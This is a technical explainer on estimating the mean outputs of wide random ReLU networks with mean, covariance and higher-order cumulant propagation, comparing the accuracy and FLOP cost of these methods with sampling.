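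With such a skewed distribution, the mean over networks is a poor guide to a typical network. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives a simple example. If each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean never changes, but in most networks the squared distance shrinks by about 1% every two layers. A few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the mean constant. For ReLU networks, a weight variance of 2/n preserves the mean square output exactly at any width, but at 32 layers and width 256 the typical value is only about 73% of the mean. Keeping the typical value constant at that width would require a weight variance of about 2.02/n.

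Caesar uses this distinction to settle a dispute over whether finite width changes the best weight variance for deep networks. Calculations of averages over networks had shown no change at order 1/n, but the best value in simulations was higher. Caesar computes the typical behavior instead and gets an increase of about 8/n in the variance parameter (the weight variance multiplied by n) for tanh networks with a small bias variance, which simulations confirm. Caesar also finds that about two fifths of the random variation in log distance is an offset specific to the network and shared by all pairs of inputs.

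Finite-width corrections describe the population of networks more accurately, but they don't give any one network's average. The ratio L/n also matters for estimating that average. Wu and colleagues conjecture that when their method tracks cumulants over inputs up to order K, its normalized error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K.

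## How are means and covariances carried through the layers?

Mean propagation and covariance propagation are the simplest estimators that follow each neuron's average through a network's own matrices. They are the K = 1 and K = 2 cases of the method of Wu and colleagues. Both alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying ReLU.

### Mean propagation

Mean propagation keeps a list μ of n estimated means and a single number v, the average variance of the neurons in the current layer.

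1. Set every mean to 0 and v to 1, which is correct for the inputs.
2. Multiply the means by the weight matrix W. Give neuron i the variance σᵢ², equal to v times the sum of the squared weights in row i.
3. For each neuron, take a Gaussian number Y with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Calculate aᵢ, the mean of ReLU(Y), and bᵢ, the mean of ReLU(Y)².
4. Use the aᵢ as the new means, and the average of bᵢ − aᵢ² over the layer as the new v.
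5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then multiply the means by the last matrix. The result is the estimate.

Step 2 introduces no error into the means, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The variances are only approximate after the first layer, because the step treats the neurons as uncorrelated and assumes they have equal variance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a separate variance for each neuron would be more accurate, but they keep only the average variance so that the method fits their general scheme.

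Step 3 has a closed formula. Write α for μ/σ, φ(α) for the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) for the area under the curve to the left of α. Then

mean of ReLU(Y) = μΦ(α) + σφ(α),

mean of ReLU(Y)² = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α).

For a standard Gaussian, these formulas give a mean of 0.399 and a second moment of 0.5, so the variance after clipping is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. When μ is several times larger than σ, ReLU rarely clips the input, so the first formula gives almost exactly μ.

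### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation replaces the single number v with a full n-by-n covariance matrix, Σ. Its diagonal entries are the neurons' variances, and the entry in row i and column j measures how neurons i and j vary together.

1. Set every mean to 0 and Σ to the identity matrix, because the inputs are independent and have variance 1.
2. Replace μ with Wμ, and Σ with WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.
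3. Calculate aᵢ and bᵢ as before, using the variance Σᵢᵢ. Also calculate cᵢ, the rate at which aᵢ rises as μᵢ rises. For ReLU, cᵢ is Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ), the probability that a Gaussian input to the neuron is positive.
4. Use the aᵢ as the new means and bᵢ − aᵢ² as the new variances. For two different neurons, multiply the old covariance Σᵢⱼ by cᵢcⱼ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then multiply the means by the last matrix.

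The matrix step now adds no error to the means μ or the covariances Σ, whatever the shape of the distribution. All the error comes from the ReLU step, which makes two approximations.

The first is to treat the sums entering the neurons as jointly Gaussian. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, note that the central limit theorem loosely justifies this. Each sum has many terms, and such sums tend to be close to Gaussian even when the terms are not.

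The approximation can fail badly in networks designed to break it. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an example with step functions in place of ReLU. A hidden neuron takes the value 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron outputs a large number A if that value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The value never exceeds 3, so the true average output is zero. But the approximation treats the hidden neuron as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both equal to 1, and such a Gaussian exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. The estimated average is therefore about 0.023A, and the error grows without limit as A increases.

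### Why one term is enough between different neurons

The other approximation is the rule Σᵢⱼ → cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ. Even for inputs that really are Gaussian, this rule is only the first term of a series that Wright and colleagues derived:

Cov(ReLU(Yᵢ), ReLU(Yⱼ)) = cᵢcⱼΣᵢⱼ + (1/2) dᵢdⱼ Σᵢⱼ² + (1/6) eᵢeⱼ Σᵢⱼ³ + …

Here c, d and e are the first, second and third derivatives of a neuron's mean output with respect to its mean input. The series follows from the Hermite expansion of ReLU. For two jointly Gaussian variables, the Hermite polynomial of degree k in one is correlated only with the polynomial of the same degree in the other, and that correlation is proportional to the kth power of the covariance.

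With means of 0 and variances of 1, the covariance of the two inputs is just their correlation ρ, and the series becomes

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

In a wide random network of width n, two different neurons usually have a correlation of around 1/√n. At width 256 this is 1/16, so the first term is 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, or about 2% of the first. This percentage falls as the width increases.

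A neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so every power of ρ is also 1 and the later terms do not shrink as the network gets wider. The first term alone would give a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341, and the size of this shortfall depends on the mean and variance of the neuron's input. Covariance propagation avoids the problem by calculating each variance from aᵢ and bᵢ, which involve only one neuron and have exact formulas. When Wu and colleagues tested the method without this separate variance calculation, the error no longer fell with width.

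### A two-neuron example

Take a network of width 2 with independent inputs x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. The first matrix produces the sums x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which also have variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.6. (The 2/n rule gives weights a variance of 1 at this width, so these weights are an ordinary size.) Call the two neurons' values after ReLU h₁ and h₂.

Each neuron's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Since each sum is positive half the time, c is 0.5 for both neurons, and the estimated covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The true covariance is 0.180. Adding the second term of the series raises the estimate to 0.179.

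Suppose the second matrix then produces the sums h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂, whose means are 0 and 0.798. If the network ended here, with one hidden layer, these would be its average outputs. Both would be exactly right because the sums entering the first ReLU are Gaussian, and the error in the estimated covariance doesn't affect the means. Mean propagation would also get both right, because its variances are still correct in the first layer.

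With a second hidden layer, ReLU acts on h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂, and the errors start to matter. Covariance propagation gives the difference a variance of 2 × (0.341 − 0.15) = 0.382 and the sum a variance of 2 × (0.341 + 0.15) = 0.982. It then applies the Gaussian formula to each. The last column below uses the true covariance of 0.180 instead of 0.15.

| Neuron in the second layer | True mean | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | With the true covariance |
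|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | 0.178 | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.227 |
| ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | 0.798 | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.924 |

For the first neuron, covariance propagation gives an estimate that is 0.068 too high. Correcting the covariance removes 0.020 of this error. The other 0.048 comes from treating h₁ − h₂ as Gaussian, although it is exactly zero about 35% of the time, whenever ReLU clips both first-layer sums to zero.

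The second neuron's input, h₁ + h₂, is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true mean stays at 0.798. But a Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance is negative 21% of the time, and setting those negative values to zero raises the estimated mean. Using the true covariance makes this estimate slightly worse, because it increases the variance and puts more of the Gaussian below zero. Mean propagation comes closest here only because it underestimates the variance.

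The errors are this large because a sum of two clipped numbers is far from Gaussian. At width 256, each sum has 256 terms, so the errors in the second layer are much smaller, though each later matrix still mixes them into the next layer's means.

### What each version costs

Mean propagation takes about 4n² FLOPs per layer, half for multiplying the means by the weight matrix and half for squaring the weights and summing the squares. For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, the total is about 1.1 million FLOPs, fewer than running the network twice.

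Covariance propagation takes far more compute because WΣWᵀ requires multiplying whole matrices. The two products take 4n³ FLOPs by the textbook rule, or 3n³ if the code uses the symmetry of the result. Wu and colleagues count about 7n³ per layer for their own code, which also has to handle higher orders. The ReLU step takes much less compute, since it needs only a few operations for each of the n² pairs of neurons.

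For the same network, 7n³ per layer comes to about 480 million FLOPs, as many as roughly 730 runs use. Covariance propagation therefore has to reach a normalized error below about 0.0014 to be worth using here. Doubling the width multiplies the FLOPs for a run by four and the FLOPs for covariance propagation by eight, so the method must become more accurate as networks get wider to remain worth using.

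### Where the formulas came from

Most of these formulas predate ARC's problem and were derived for other uses. Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, wanted to infer hidden causes, such as the depth of a scene, from sensory data. Their models passed Gaussian variables through various nonlinear functions, and Frey and Hinton gave formulas for the resulting means and variances, including for ReLU.

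Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, applied formulas of this kind layer by layer to estimate how uncertain a network's output is when its inputs are uncertain. They kept a mean and a variance for each neuron but no covariances, which makes the method fast but can lead to large errors. Kuang and Lin illustrate this with a layer of m neurons that all copy the same input, which has variance 1, followed by an output that averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is also 1, but a method that treats the copies as independent gives 1/m.

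Covariances were harder to calculate. Bibi and colleagues, also in 2018, published a formula for the covariance of two ReLU outputs and used it to study how noise affects image classifiers. According to Wright and colleagues, the formula applies only when the Gaussian inputs to the neurons have mean zero. That holds in the first layer of ARC's networks but not in later ones, where an estimator has to track the means.

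According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues (2022) explained how to carry cumulants of any order through a network with Hermite expansions, and trained small image classifiers by propagating the cumulants of each class of images. However, Fischer and colleagues' code and error analysis went no further than covariances.

Wright and colleagues then gave the covariance series above, which holds for any means and for many activation functions. One can cut it off at the desired accuracy. ARC's covariance propagation uses this method, keeping one term of the series for covariances between different neurons and using exact variances on the diagonal.

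Kuang and Lin replaced the series with a closed formula for several activation functions, including ReLU. They also covered residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. The formula is closed only in a loose sense, because it contains the probability that two correlated Gaussians both fall below given limits, which their code evaluates by numerical integration at ten points. They present exact off-diagonal covariances as new, but for ReLU their own appendix cites a 1990 statistics paper that derives the result in another way.

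They also prove an error bound. If the spread of the inputs shrinks by a factor of λ, the error of their method falls as 1/λ⁴, compared with 1/λ² for the common shortcut of replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around the average input. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it applies to inputs with a small spread, whereas ARC's inputs have variance 1. The shortcut would be useless on ARC's networks because it would always guess zero. Their average input is zero, and a ReLU network without bias terms maps zero to zero.

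### Do exact covariances matter in wide networks?

Wu and colleagues conclude from their error analysis that using exact covariances between different neurons would have a lower-order effect in the width, and so would hardly change the mean squared error on random networks. This is clearly right for a single pair of neurons, because the covariance is about 1/√n and the terms that ARC drops are about 1/n.

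Each neuron in the next layer adds up the dropped terms from all n² pairs, but the weights have random signs, so most of the total cancels. By a rough calculation, the remainder typically changes the variance of a second-layer neuron by about 0.8/n. At width 256, this is a change of about 0.003 in a variance of about 1.4, which shifts the neuron's estimated mean by at most about 0.0005.

That error is small, but the typical error of covariance propagation also falls as 1/n. The two errors therefore seem to shrink at the same rate, so exact covariances may offer a modest improvement that persists at large width.

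Neither paper compares the two versions on random networks with several layers. Kuang and Lin compare their formula with one to five terms of the series on networks with a single hidden layer and uncertain weights. On the two data sets they highlight, each added term improved the score, and the exact formula scored best. But the score depends on the output's variance as well as its mean, and covariances affect the variance even with one hidden layer. For the average output of a wide random network, the Gaussian assumption is probably the larger source of error, and no formula for the covariances can remove it.

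## How do higher-order corrections shrink the error?

Wu and colleagues extend covariance propagation by using cumulants of order 3 and above to track how far the sums entering each layer depart from a Gaussian shape. By their analysis, tracking cumulants up to order K in a network of width n gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. Each added order therefore divides the error by roughly n, but it also multiplies the work by roughly n. Sampling has the same tradeoff, since n times as many runs divide its error by n, so which method is more accurate for the same amount of work depends on details other than these rates.

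### Cumulants

The cumulant κ(X₁, …, Xₖ) measures the part of the joint behavior of k variables that smaller groups of them do not account for. Its definition starts from the average of the product of the variables. List every way of partitioning the variables into groups, multiply together the cumulants of the groups in each partition, and add up the results. The total has to equal the average of the product. For one, two and three variables this means

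E[X] = κ(X),

E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y),

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

The first line defines κ(X) as the mean, and the second defines κ(X, Y) as the covariance. The third defines the third-order cumulant as E[XYZ] minus the other four terms.

Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and Z is their product. All three means are zero, and so are all three covariances, because any two of the variables are independent. But XYZ always equals 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. A method that tracked only means and covariances would estimate the average of XYZ as 0.

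A variable can also appear more than once. Let h be the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0.399, variance 0.341 and average cube 0.798. The third line gives

κ(h, h, h) = 0.798 − 3 × 0.341 × 0.399 − 0.399³ = 0.326.

It is positive because h has a long tail to the right and none to the left. For a Gaussian variable it would be zero.

### The 2022 version

The general algorithm comes from an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which applies it to arithmetic circuits. These circuits combine random inputs by addition and multiplication. The algorithm goes through the circuit one operation at a time, computes the cumulants of each new value from those of earlier values, and treats any cumulant it does not track as zero. This extends the usual presumption that two quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between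 them.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu do not think zero is the right default for a cumulant, because it can produce impossible answers. Take an exponential random variable with mean 1 and subtract 1 to get X, which has mean 0, variance 1, and third and fourth cumulants 2 and 6. The average of (X² − 2X − 1)² is 4. If we keep the third cumulant but set the fourth to zero, the same calculation gives −2. A square can't have a negative average, so no real distribution has the cumulants 0, 1, 2, 0. This particular failure occurs only when the third cumulant is large, and in random networks of large width n, the third cumulants of the sums entering a layer are only of order 1/n.

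They also reported that higher orders kept improving their estimates, but published no experiments and had no theorem about accuracy. Wu and colleagues had to extend the method to functions like ReLU that are neither sums nor products, and to work out which cumulants can be ignored in a wide network.

### Hermite coefficients

To pass cumulants through ReLU, the method first writes ReLU as a series of polynomials. The Hermite polynomials begin with 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, and they are mutually uncorrelated when x is a standard Gaussian. Suppose a neuron's input has mean μ and variance σ², and let p(y) be the Gaussian density with that mean and variance. For an activation function f, the Hermite coefficient of degree k is

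fₖ = (1/σᵏ) ∫ f(y) Heₖ((y − μ)/σ) p(y) dy,

where Heₖ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. For ReLU with mean 0 and variance 1, f₀ is the average output, 0.399, and f₁ is 0.5. The next coefficient, f₂, is the average of ReLU(y)(y² − 1), which is 0.798 − 0.399 = 0.399. After that, f₃ is 0 and f₄ is −0.399.

The function itself is the sum of the terms fₖσᵏHeₖ((y − μ)/σ)/k!. Keeping the first three gives

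ReLU(y) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5y + 0.199(y² − 1).

The best quadratic approximation to ReLU for standard Gaussian inputs has a mean squared error of 0.011, which is small compared with ReLU's variance of 0.341.

The coefficient fₖ is also the kth derivative of the neuron's mean output with respect to its mean input, so the factors c, d and e in the covariance series are f₁, f₂ and f₃. Each neuron has its own coefficients because each has its own mean and variance. For ReLU, all the coefficients have closed formulas.

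### Adding up diagrams

The matrix step works the same way at every order, and it is exact. If h is the list of outputs of one layer and Z the list of sums entering the next, then

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) = the sum over all a, b, c of Wᵢₐ Wⱼb Wₖc κ(hₐ, hb, hc),

where W is the weight matrix.

The activation step is harder. It has to express a cumulant of the outputs f(Z₁), …, f(Zᵣ) through the cumulants of the inputs Z₁, …, Zᵣ. Wu and colleagues do this by summing over diagrams:

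1. Draw one circle for each of the r neurons, and put any number of dots in each circle.
2. Divide all the dots into groups. A group may contain dots from several circles.
3. Discard the diagram if the groups do not link all the circles into one piece. Also discard it if any group consists of just one or two dots from a single circle.
4. Otherwise, multiply together fₖ/k! for each circle with k dots and, for each group, the cumulant of the inputs whose dots it contains.
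5. Add up the results over all diagrams, counting the dots in a circle as distinct.

A disconnected diagram is a product of lower-order cumulants, which the definition of a cumulant subtracts. A group of one or two dots in a single circle would represent the mean or variance of one input, which the Hermite coefficients already account for.

With two neurons and Gaussian inputs, every surviving group joins one dot in one circle to one dot in the other. If each circle has k dots, there are k! ways to pair them, and together these pairings contribute fₖ(i)fₖ(j)Σᵢⱼᵏ/k!. Summing these terms over k gives the covariance series of Wright and colleagues.

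The simplest new diagram corrects a mean. It has one circle with three dots, all in one group, and contributes f₃κ(Z, Z, Z)/6. In the two-neuron example from covariance propagation, a second-layer neuron received the sum h₁ + h₂ of two clipped Gaussians. Its true mean after ReLU was 0.798, and the Gaussian formula with the correct variance gave 0.924. The third cumulant of h₁ + h₂ is 1.66 and f₃ for this neuron is −0.221, so the correction is −0.061 and the estimate falls to 0.863. The diagram with four dots in the group adds f₄κ(Z, Z, Z, Z)/24, which is −0.011, and lowers the estimate to 0.852. Together the two corrections remove more than half of the error, even though a sum of two clipped Gaussians is about as far from Gaussian as these networks get.

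Another diagram shows where third cumulants come from. The sums entering the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian, so all their cumulants above order 2 are zero. Take three different neurons i, j and k in that layer, with one dot in i, two in j and one in k. One group joins the dot in i to a dot in j, and another joins the dot in k to the remaining dot in j. There are two ways to do this, which cancels the 1/2! for the circle with two dots. The contribution to κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ) is therefore

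f₁(i) f₂(j) f₁(k) Σᵢⱼ Σⱼₖ.

With variances of 1 and correlations of 1/16, this is 0.5 × 0.399 × 0.5/256, or about 0.0004. Two more chains of this kind have i or k in the middle. The factor f₂ measures the curvature of the activation function. If the function were linear, f₂ would be zero and the outputs would stay Gaussian.

### Which terms are small enough to drop

For ReLU there are infinitely many diagrams, so the method has to drop all but a few. This requires knowing how large the cumulants are.

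Take the third-order cumulant of three different sums entering a layer, and average its square over the random weights. The weights have random signs, so only matching terms survive, and the result is

(2/n)³ × the sum over all a, b, c of κ(hₐ, hb, hc)².

There are n terms in which a, b and c are the same neuron, and each is a constant. About 3n² terms involve two different neurons, and each is of order 1/n. The remaining terms, about n³ of them, involve three different neurons, and each is of order 1/n². Each group adds up to order n. The mean square of the cumulant is therefore of order n/n³ = 1/n², so the cumulant is typically of order 1/n.

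Wu and colleagues prove the general version for polynomial activation functions. The mean square of an order-r cumulant of the sums is at most of order 1/nʳ⁻¹, or 1/nʳ⁻² if every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times.

| Cumulant of the sums entering a layer | Mean square, at most of order |
|---|---|
| Variance, κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ) | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/n |
| Any third-order cumulant | 1/n² |
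| Fourth-order, κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) or κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zᵢ) | 1/n² |
| Any other fourth-order cumulant | 1/n³ |

Multiplying the entries for a diagram's groups gives its size. To reach an error of order 1/nᴷ, the method drops every diagram whose mean square is of order 1/nᴷ or smaller. The three-dot correction to the mean and the three-neuron chain are both of order 1/n², so the method keeps them at K = 3 and drops them at K = 2.

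### Neurons that appear twice

This way of sorting diagrams fails when a cumulant of the outputs contains the same neuron more than once. The later terms then don't shrink as width grows, as with the variances in covariance propagation, so any cutoff leaves an error that remains in wide networks. For κ(h, h, h), where h is again the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, the three chain diagrams give 0.299, while the true value is 0.326.

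The solution is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. The square of a neuron's output is also a function of that neuron's input, and it has Hermite coefficients of its own. A cumulant with repeats then reduces to cumulants without them, for example

κ(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ) = κ(hᵢ², hⱼ) − 2κ(hᵢ)κ(hᵢ, hⱼ).

Each cumulant on the right involves different neurons, so its diagrams shrink with width and a cutoff is safe. Wu and colleagues call cumulants like κ(hᵢ², hⱼ) power cumulants. A cumulant of a single neuron can be computed without diagrams linking copies of that neuron. For example, the third cumulant of h follows from the averages of h, h² and h³. At K = 2, this adjustment is the separate variance calculation in covariance propagation.

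### An extra number for odd K

The table of sizes shows another problem, which affects only odd K. At K = 2, the largest cumulants the method ignores are third-order, and their mean square of 1/n² matches the target error. At K = 3, the largest it ignores are fourth-order. Most of these have a mean square of order 1/n³, as required, but those in which the neurons pair up have a mean square of order 1/n², which is too large.

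Tracking all n⁴ fourth-order cumulants would take about n times as much computation. It is enough to track the full trace, which is the sum of κ(hₐ, hₐ, hb, hb) over all a and b. When the weight matrix mixes the outputs, κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ) contains the sum of Wᵢₐ² Wⱼb² κ(hₐ, hₐ, hb, hb). The squared weights are all positive and average 2/n, so this sum is close to 4/n² times the full trace. The other terms contain products of weights with random signs and mostly cancel.

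The same reasoning explains why mean propagation, the K = 1 case, has to keep the average variance although it ignores covariances. The variance of every sum in the next layer is about twice that average. The method needs no such addition when K is even.

Wu and colleagues tested how much power cumulants and the extra trace matter by removing both. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers, the error of the full method followed 1/nᴷ once the network was wide. Without the two components, the error stayed level as the width grew, and at width 256 the method was no longer competitive with sampling. Because both were removed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributes at K = 3. Their effects can be separated at the other values of K, since power cumulants make no difference at K = 1 and there is no extra trace at K = 2 or K = 4.

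### The factorized and augmented versions

At K = 3, the slowest step is multiplying the third-order cumulants by the weights. There are n³ cumulants, and applying the weight matrix to each of their three indices takes time of order n⁴. The factorized version computes the same result in time of order n³.

It relies on the form of the chain diagram. For a fixed middle neuron t, the chain's value is a number that depends only on i multiplied by a number that depends only on k. The whole collection of n³ values is therefore a sum of n simple products, one for each choice of t. In general, the method stores three tables A, B and C, each with n rows and J columns, such that

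κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ) = the sum over t of Aᵢₜ Bⱼₜ Cₖₜ,

averaged over the orderings of i, j and k. Applying the weights now means computing WA, WB and WC, which takes time of order n²J. Since J is proportional to n, this is n³.

The tables grow with depth, because every layer produces new diagrams. At K = 3 each layer adds 6n columns: 2n for the chains, 2n for diagrams that use the full trace, and 2n to correct the entries with repeated neurons. Later layers therefore cost more, and the total cost grows as L² instead of L. The leading terms in the FLOP counts are:

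| K | Basic version | Factorized version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4n²L | same |
| 2 | 7n³L | same |
| 3 | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

At width 256 with four hidden layers, the leading terms for K = 3 are about 40 billion FLOPs for the basic version and 8 billion for the factorized one. This fivefold reduction is much smaller than the factor of 256 in the asymptotic rates. If the network gets deeper while the width stays fixed, the factorized version eventually needs more FLOPs than the basic one.

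For larger K, the method writes the highest-order cumulants as sums of products of two smaller tables. This works because the highest-order diagrams with loops contribute little enough to drop, and a diagram of several groups without loops can be split at a single neuron.

The augmented version uses extra computation to reduce the error. At K = 3, it tracks more than the full trace of the fourth-order cumulants but less than all of them, by summing κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₐ, hₐ) over a alone, which leaves an n-by-n matrix. Tracking this matrix takes time of order n³, so the leading term in the basic version's running time does not change. The error is still of order 1/n³, but with a smaller constant. In the factorized version, however, the leading term in the computation at K = 3 rises from 30n³L² to 72n³L².

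### What Wu and colleagues proved

The two theorems concern networks of width n with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. The tolerance ε may depend on n but must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

- **Theorem 5.1:** There is an estimator whose mean squared error, averaged over random networks, is O(ε²) for every output as n grows, and which runs in time O(n²/ε²).
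- **Theorem 5.2:** If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the estimator can run in time O(n/ε²).

Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the basic version of cumulant propagation matches it up to a constant factor, and the factorized version is faster by a factor of n. These times assume ordinary matrix multiplication rather than asymptotically faster algorithms.

The theorems look weaker than the rates would suggest. An error of 1/nᴷ takes sampling nᴷ runs, so the orders compare like this:

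| K | Error | Basic version | Factorized version | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | same | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | same | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

In every row the basic version is faster than sampling by a factor of n, and from K = 3 the factorized version is faster by n². The speedup is smaller when the tolerance falls between two rows, because K must be a whole number. For an error of 1/n²·¹, sampling takes time of order n⁴·¹, and the estimator needs K = 3 because K = 2 is not accurate enough. The basic version then takes n⁴, which is only n⁰·¹ times faster than sampling, or 1.7 times at width 256. The factorized version takes n³, which is n¹·¹ times faster. The theorems have to cover these worst cases, so they guarantee a factor of 1 for the basic version and n for the factorized version. Theorem 5.2 excludes looser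 tolerances because rounding K up can leave the estimator at K = 2, where factorizing saves nothing, as happens for an error of 1/n¹·¹.

Most of the factor of n², which would be 65,536 at width 256, disappears at realistic sizes. With four hidden layers and K = 3, the conjectured error bound, (L/n)ᴷ up to a constant, is 64 times 1/n³. The factorized version takes 480n³ FLOPs to leading order, while n runs of the network take 10n³, which removes another factor of 48. That leaves a factor of about 20, before allowing for the unknown constant in the error. ARC acknowledges that the theorems guarantee nothing at any particular width.

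### How the proof works, and where it stops

The main step is a bound on sums like the one over κ(hₐ, hb, hc)² above. Wu and colleagues show that if shared neuron indices link all the factors in a product of cumulants from one layer, the sum of that product over all the indices is at most of order n, however many factors and indices there are.

The proof goes layer by layer. For the network's inputs, the only nonzero cumulants are the variances, so all the linked indices must be equal and the sum is exactly n. An activation function replaces each cumulant with connected diagrams, which leaves the expression connected. At a weight matrix, averaging over the Gaussian weights pairs the weights. Each pair contributes a factor of 2/n and may split the expression into one more piece, but each piece is at most of order n, so the 2/n offsets the factor from the extra piece. The sizes in the table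 of cumulants follow from this bound.

A similar argument shows that the estimated cumulants have mean squared errors of order 1/nᴷ at every layer. Each layer adds error from the diagrams it drops, which are chosen to be small enough, and passes on earlier errors without changing their order in n. The constants may grow at each layer, so the theorems hold the depth fixed.

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems do not formally cover the networks in the experiments. A polynomial's Hermite coefficients are zero beyond some degree, which makes the sum over diagrams finite. For ReLU the sum is infinite, and Wu and colleagues do not expect it to converge at any fixed width. They expect an asymptotic series, in which a fixed cutoff becomes more accurate as the width grows but adding terms at a given width may not help. ReLU's coefficients also grow without limit as the variance of a neuron's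 input approaches zero, so a proof would have to show that such small variances are rare. Wu and colleagues believe both difficulties can be overcome. For now, the evidence for ReLU is their measurements, which follow the predicted rates on wide networks. On narrow networks, raising K sometimes increased the error.

The theorems also need the condition on the tolerance ε, because if ε could shrink faster than every power of 1/n, no fixed K would be enough, and the constants in the proof depend on K. The theorems therefore don't cover a network of fixed width as the tolerance goes to zero. Sampling can always reach a smaller error in that case with more runs, and nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match it.

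## When does layer-by-layer propagation beat sampling?

The theorems guarantee that factorized cumulant propagation beats sampling once a network is wide enough for its depth, but they don't give the required width. Wu and colleagues looked for it experimentally, using ReLU networks of widths 4 to 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers, K from 1 to 4, and five random seeds per setting. To vary the depth, they stopped the same network after different numbers of layers, so results at neighboring depths are not independent.

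### ARC's measurements

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions have a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling does for the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, their error is 10 to 100 times smaller, and some version of the method beats sampling at every scale of budget across seven orders of magnitude, starting at about a million FLOPs, which is what mean propagation takes. With eight hidden layers, the lower orders still beat sampling, but K = 4 loses to it.

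The methods do poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones. Some normalized errors exceeded 10, where 1 is the error of a single run.

The gains don't depend on ReLU. Wu and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they repeated the experiment at width 256 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input z by Φ(z), and with tanh. They added random biases to the tanh networks because without them every average output is zero by symmetry.

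On B200 GPUs, propagation still beat sampling in wall-clock time with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than when measured in FLOPs. ARC's code spends most of its time on a small fraction of the FLOPs, which it runs inefficiently in Python. It also computes duplicate values, which the FLOP counts exclude because a better program would skip them. For example, the covariance of neurons i and j equals that of j and i, and higher cumulants contain many more duplicates. For the basic version at K = 4, the matrix multiplications take about 6.4 times as many FLOPs as counted. ARC expects better code to close most of the gap between the wall-clock and FLOP results, but nobody has yet shown this for deeper networks.

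### How the error grows with depth

Each sampling run computes every layer exactly, so N inputs give a normalized error of 1/N at any depth. But propagation makes a new approximation at every ReLU, and the resulting errors carry forward into later layers. Based on a heuristic analysis, Wu and colleagues conjecture that propagation's normalized error is at most c_K(L/n)ᴷ, where c_K depends only on K. At a fixed width n, doubling the depth L would multiply this bound by 4 at K = 2 and by 16 at K = 4.

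They tested this loosely, by drawing a line with the predicted slope through the deepest measured point and finding that the errors roughly followed it at large depth. Cipo, writing for the contest entrant Team Puffi, instead fitted the slope in *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*. On 30 networks of width 256, the error between layers 8 and 32 grew as L^2.69 for K = 3 and as L^4.13 for K = 4, fairly close to the predicted powers of 3 and 4. Neither test varied the width.

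The conjecture also gives a crossover depth, if one can estimate its constants. Measurements on the contest networks, which have 32 layers of 256 neurons, provide rough values. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) ran ARC's code with K = 2 on 40 of these networks and got a mean squared error of 6.28 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by the output variance, about 0.0405, gives a normalized error of 0.0016. Since L/n is 1/8, c₂ is about 0.1. The same calculation with Cipo's measurements gives about 0.1 for c₃ and about 0.4 for c₄.

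By ARC's count, covariance propagation costs as much as 3.5n runs. It therefore breaks even with sampling when 0.1 × L²/n² equals 1/(3.5n), which happens at L² ≈ 2.9n, or 27 layers at width 256. The same calculation for the factorized versions gives the other rows:

| Method | Cost, in runs of the network | Crossover depth grows as | Estimate at width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 3.5n | n^0.5 | 27 layers |
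| K = 3, factorized | 15nL | n^0.5 | 14 layers |
| K = 4, factorized | 12n²L | n^0.4 | 7 layers |

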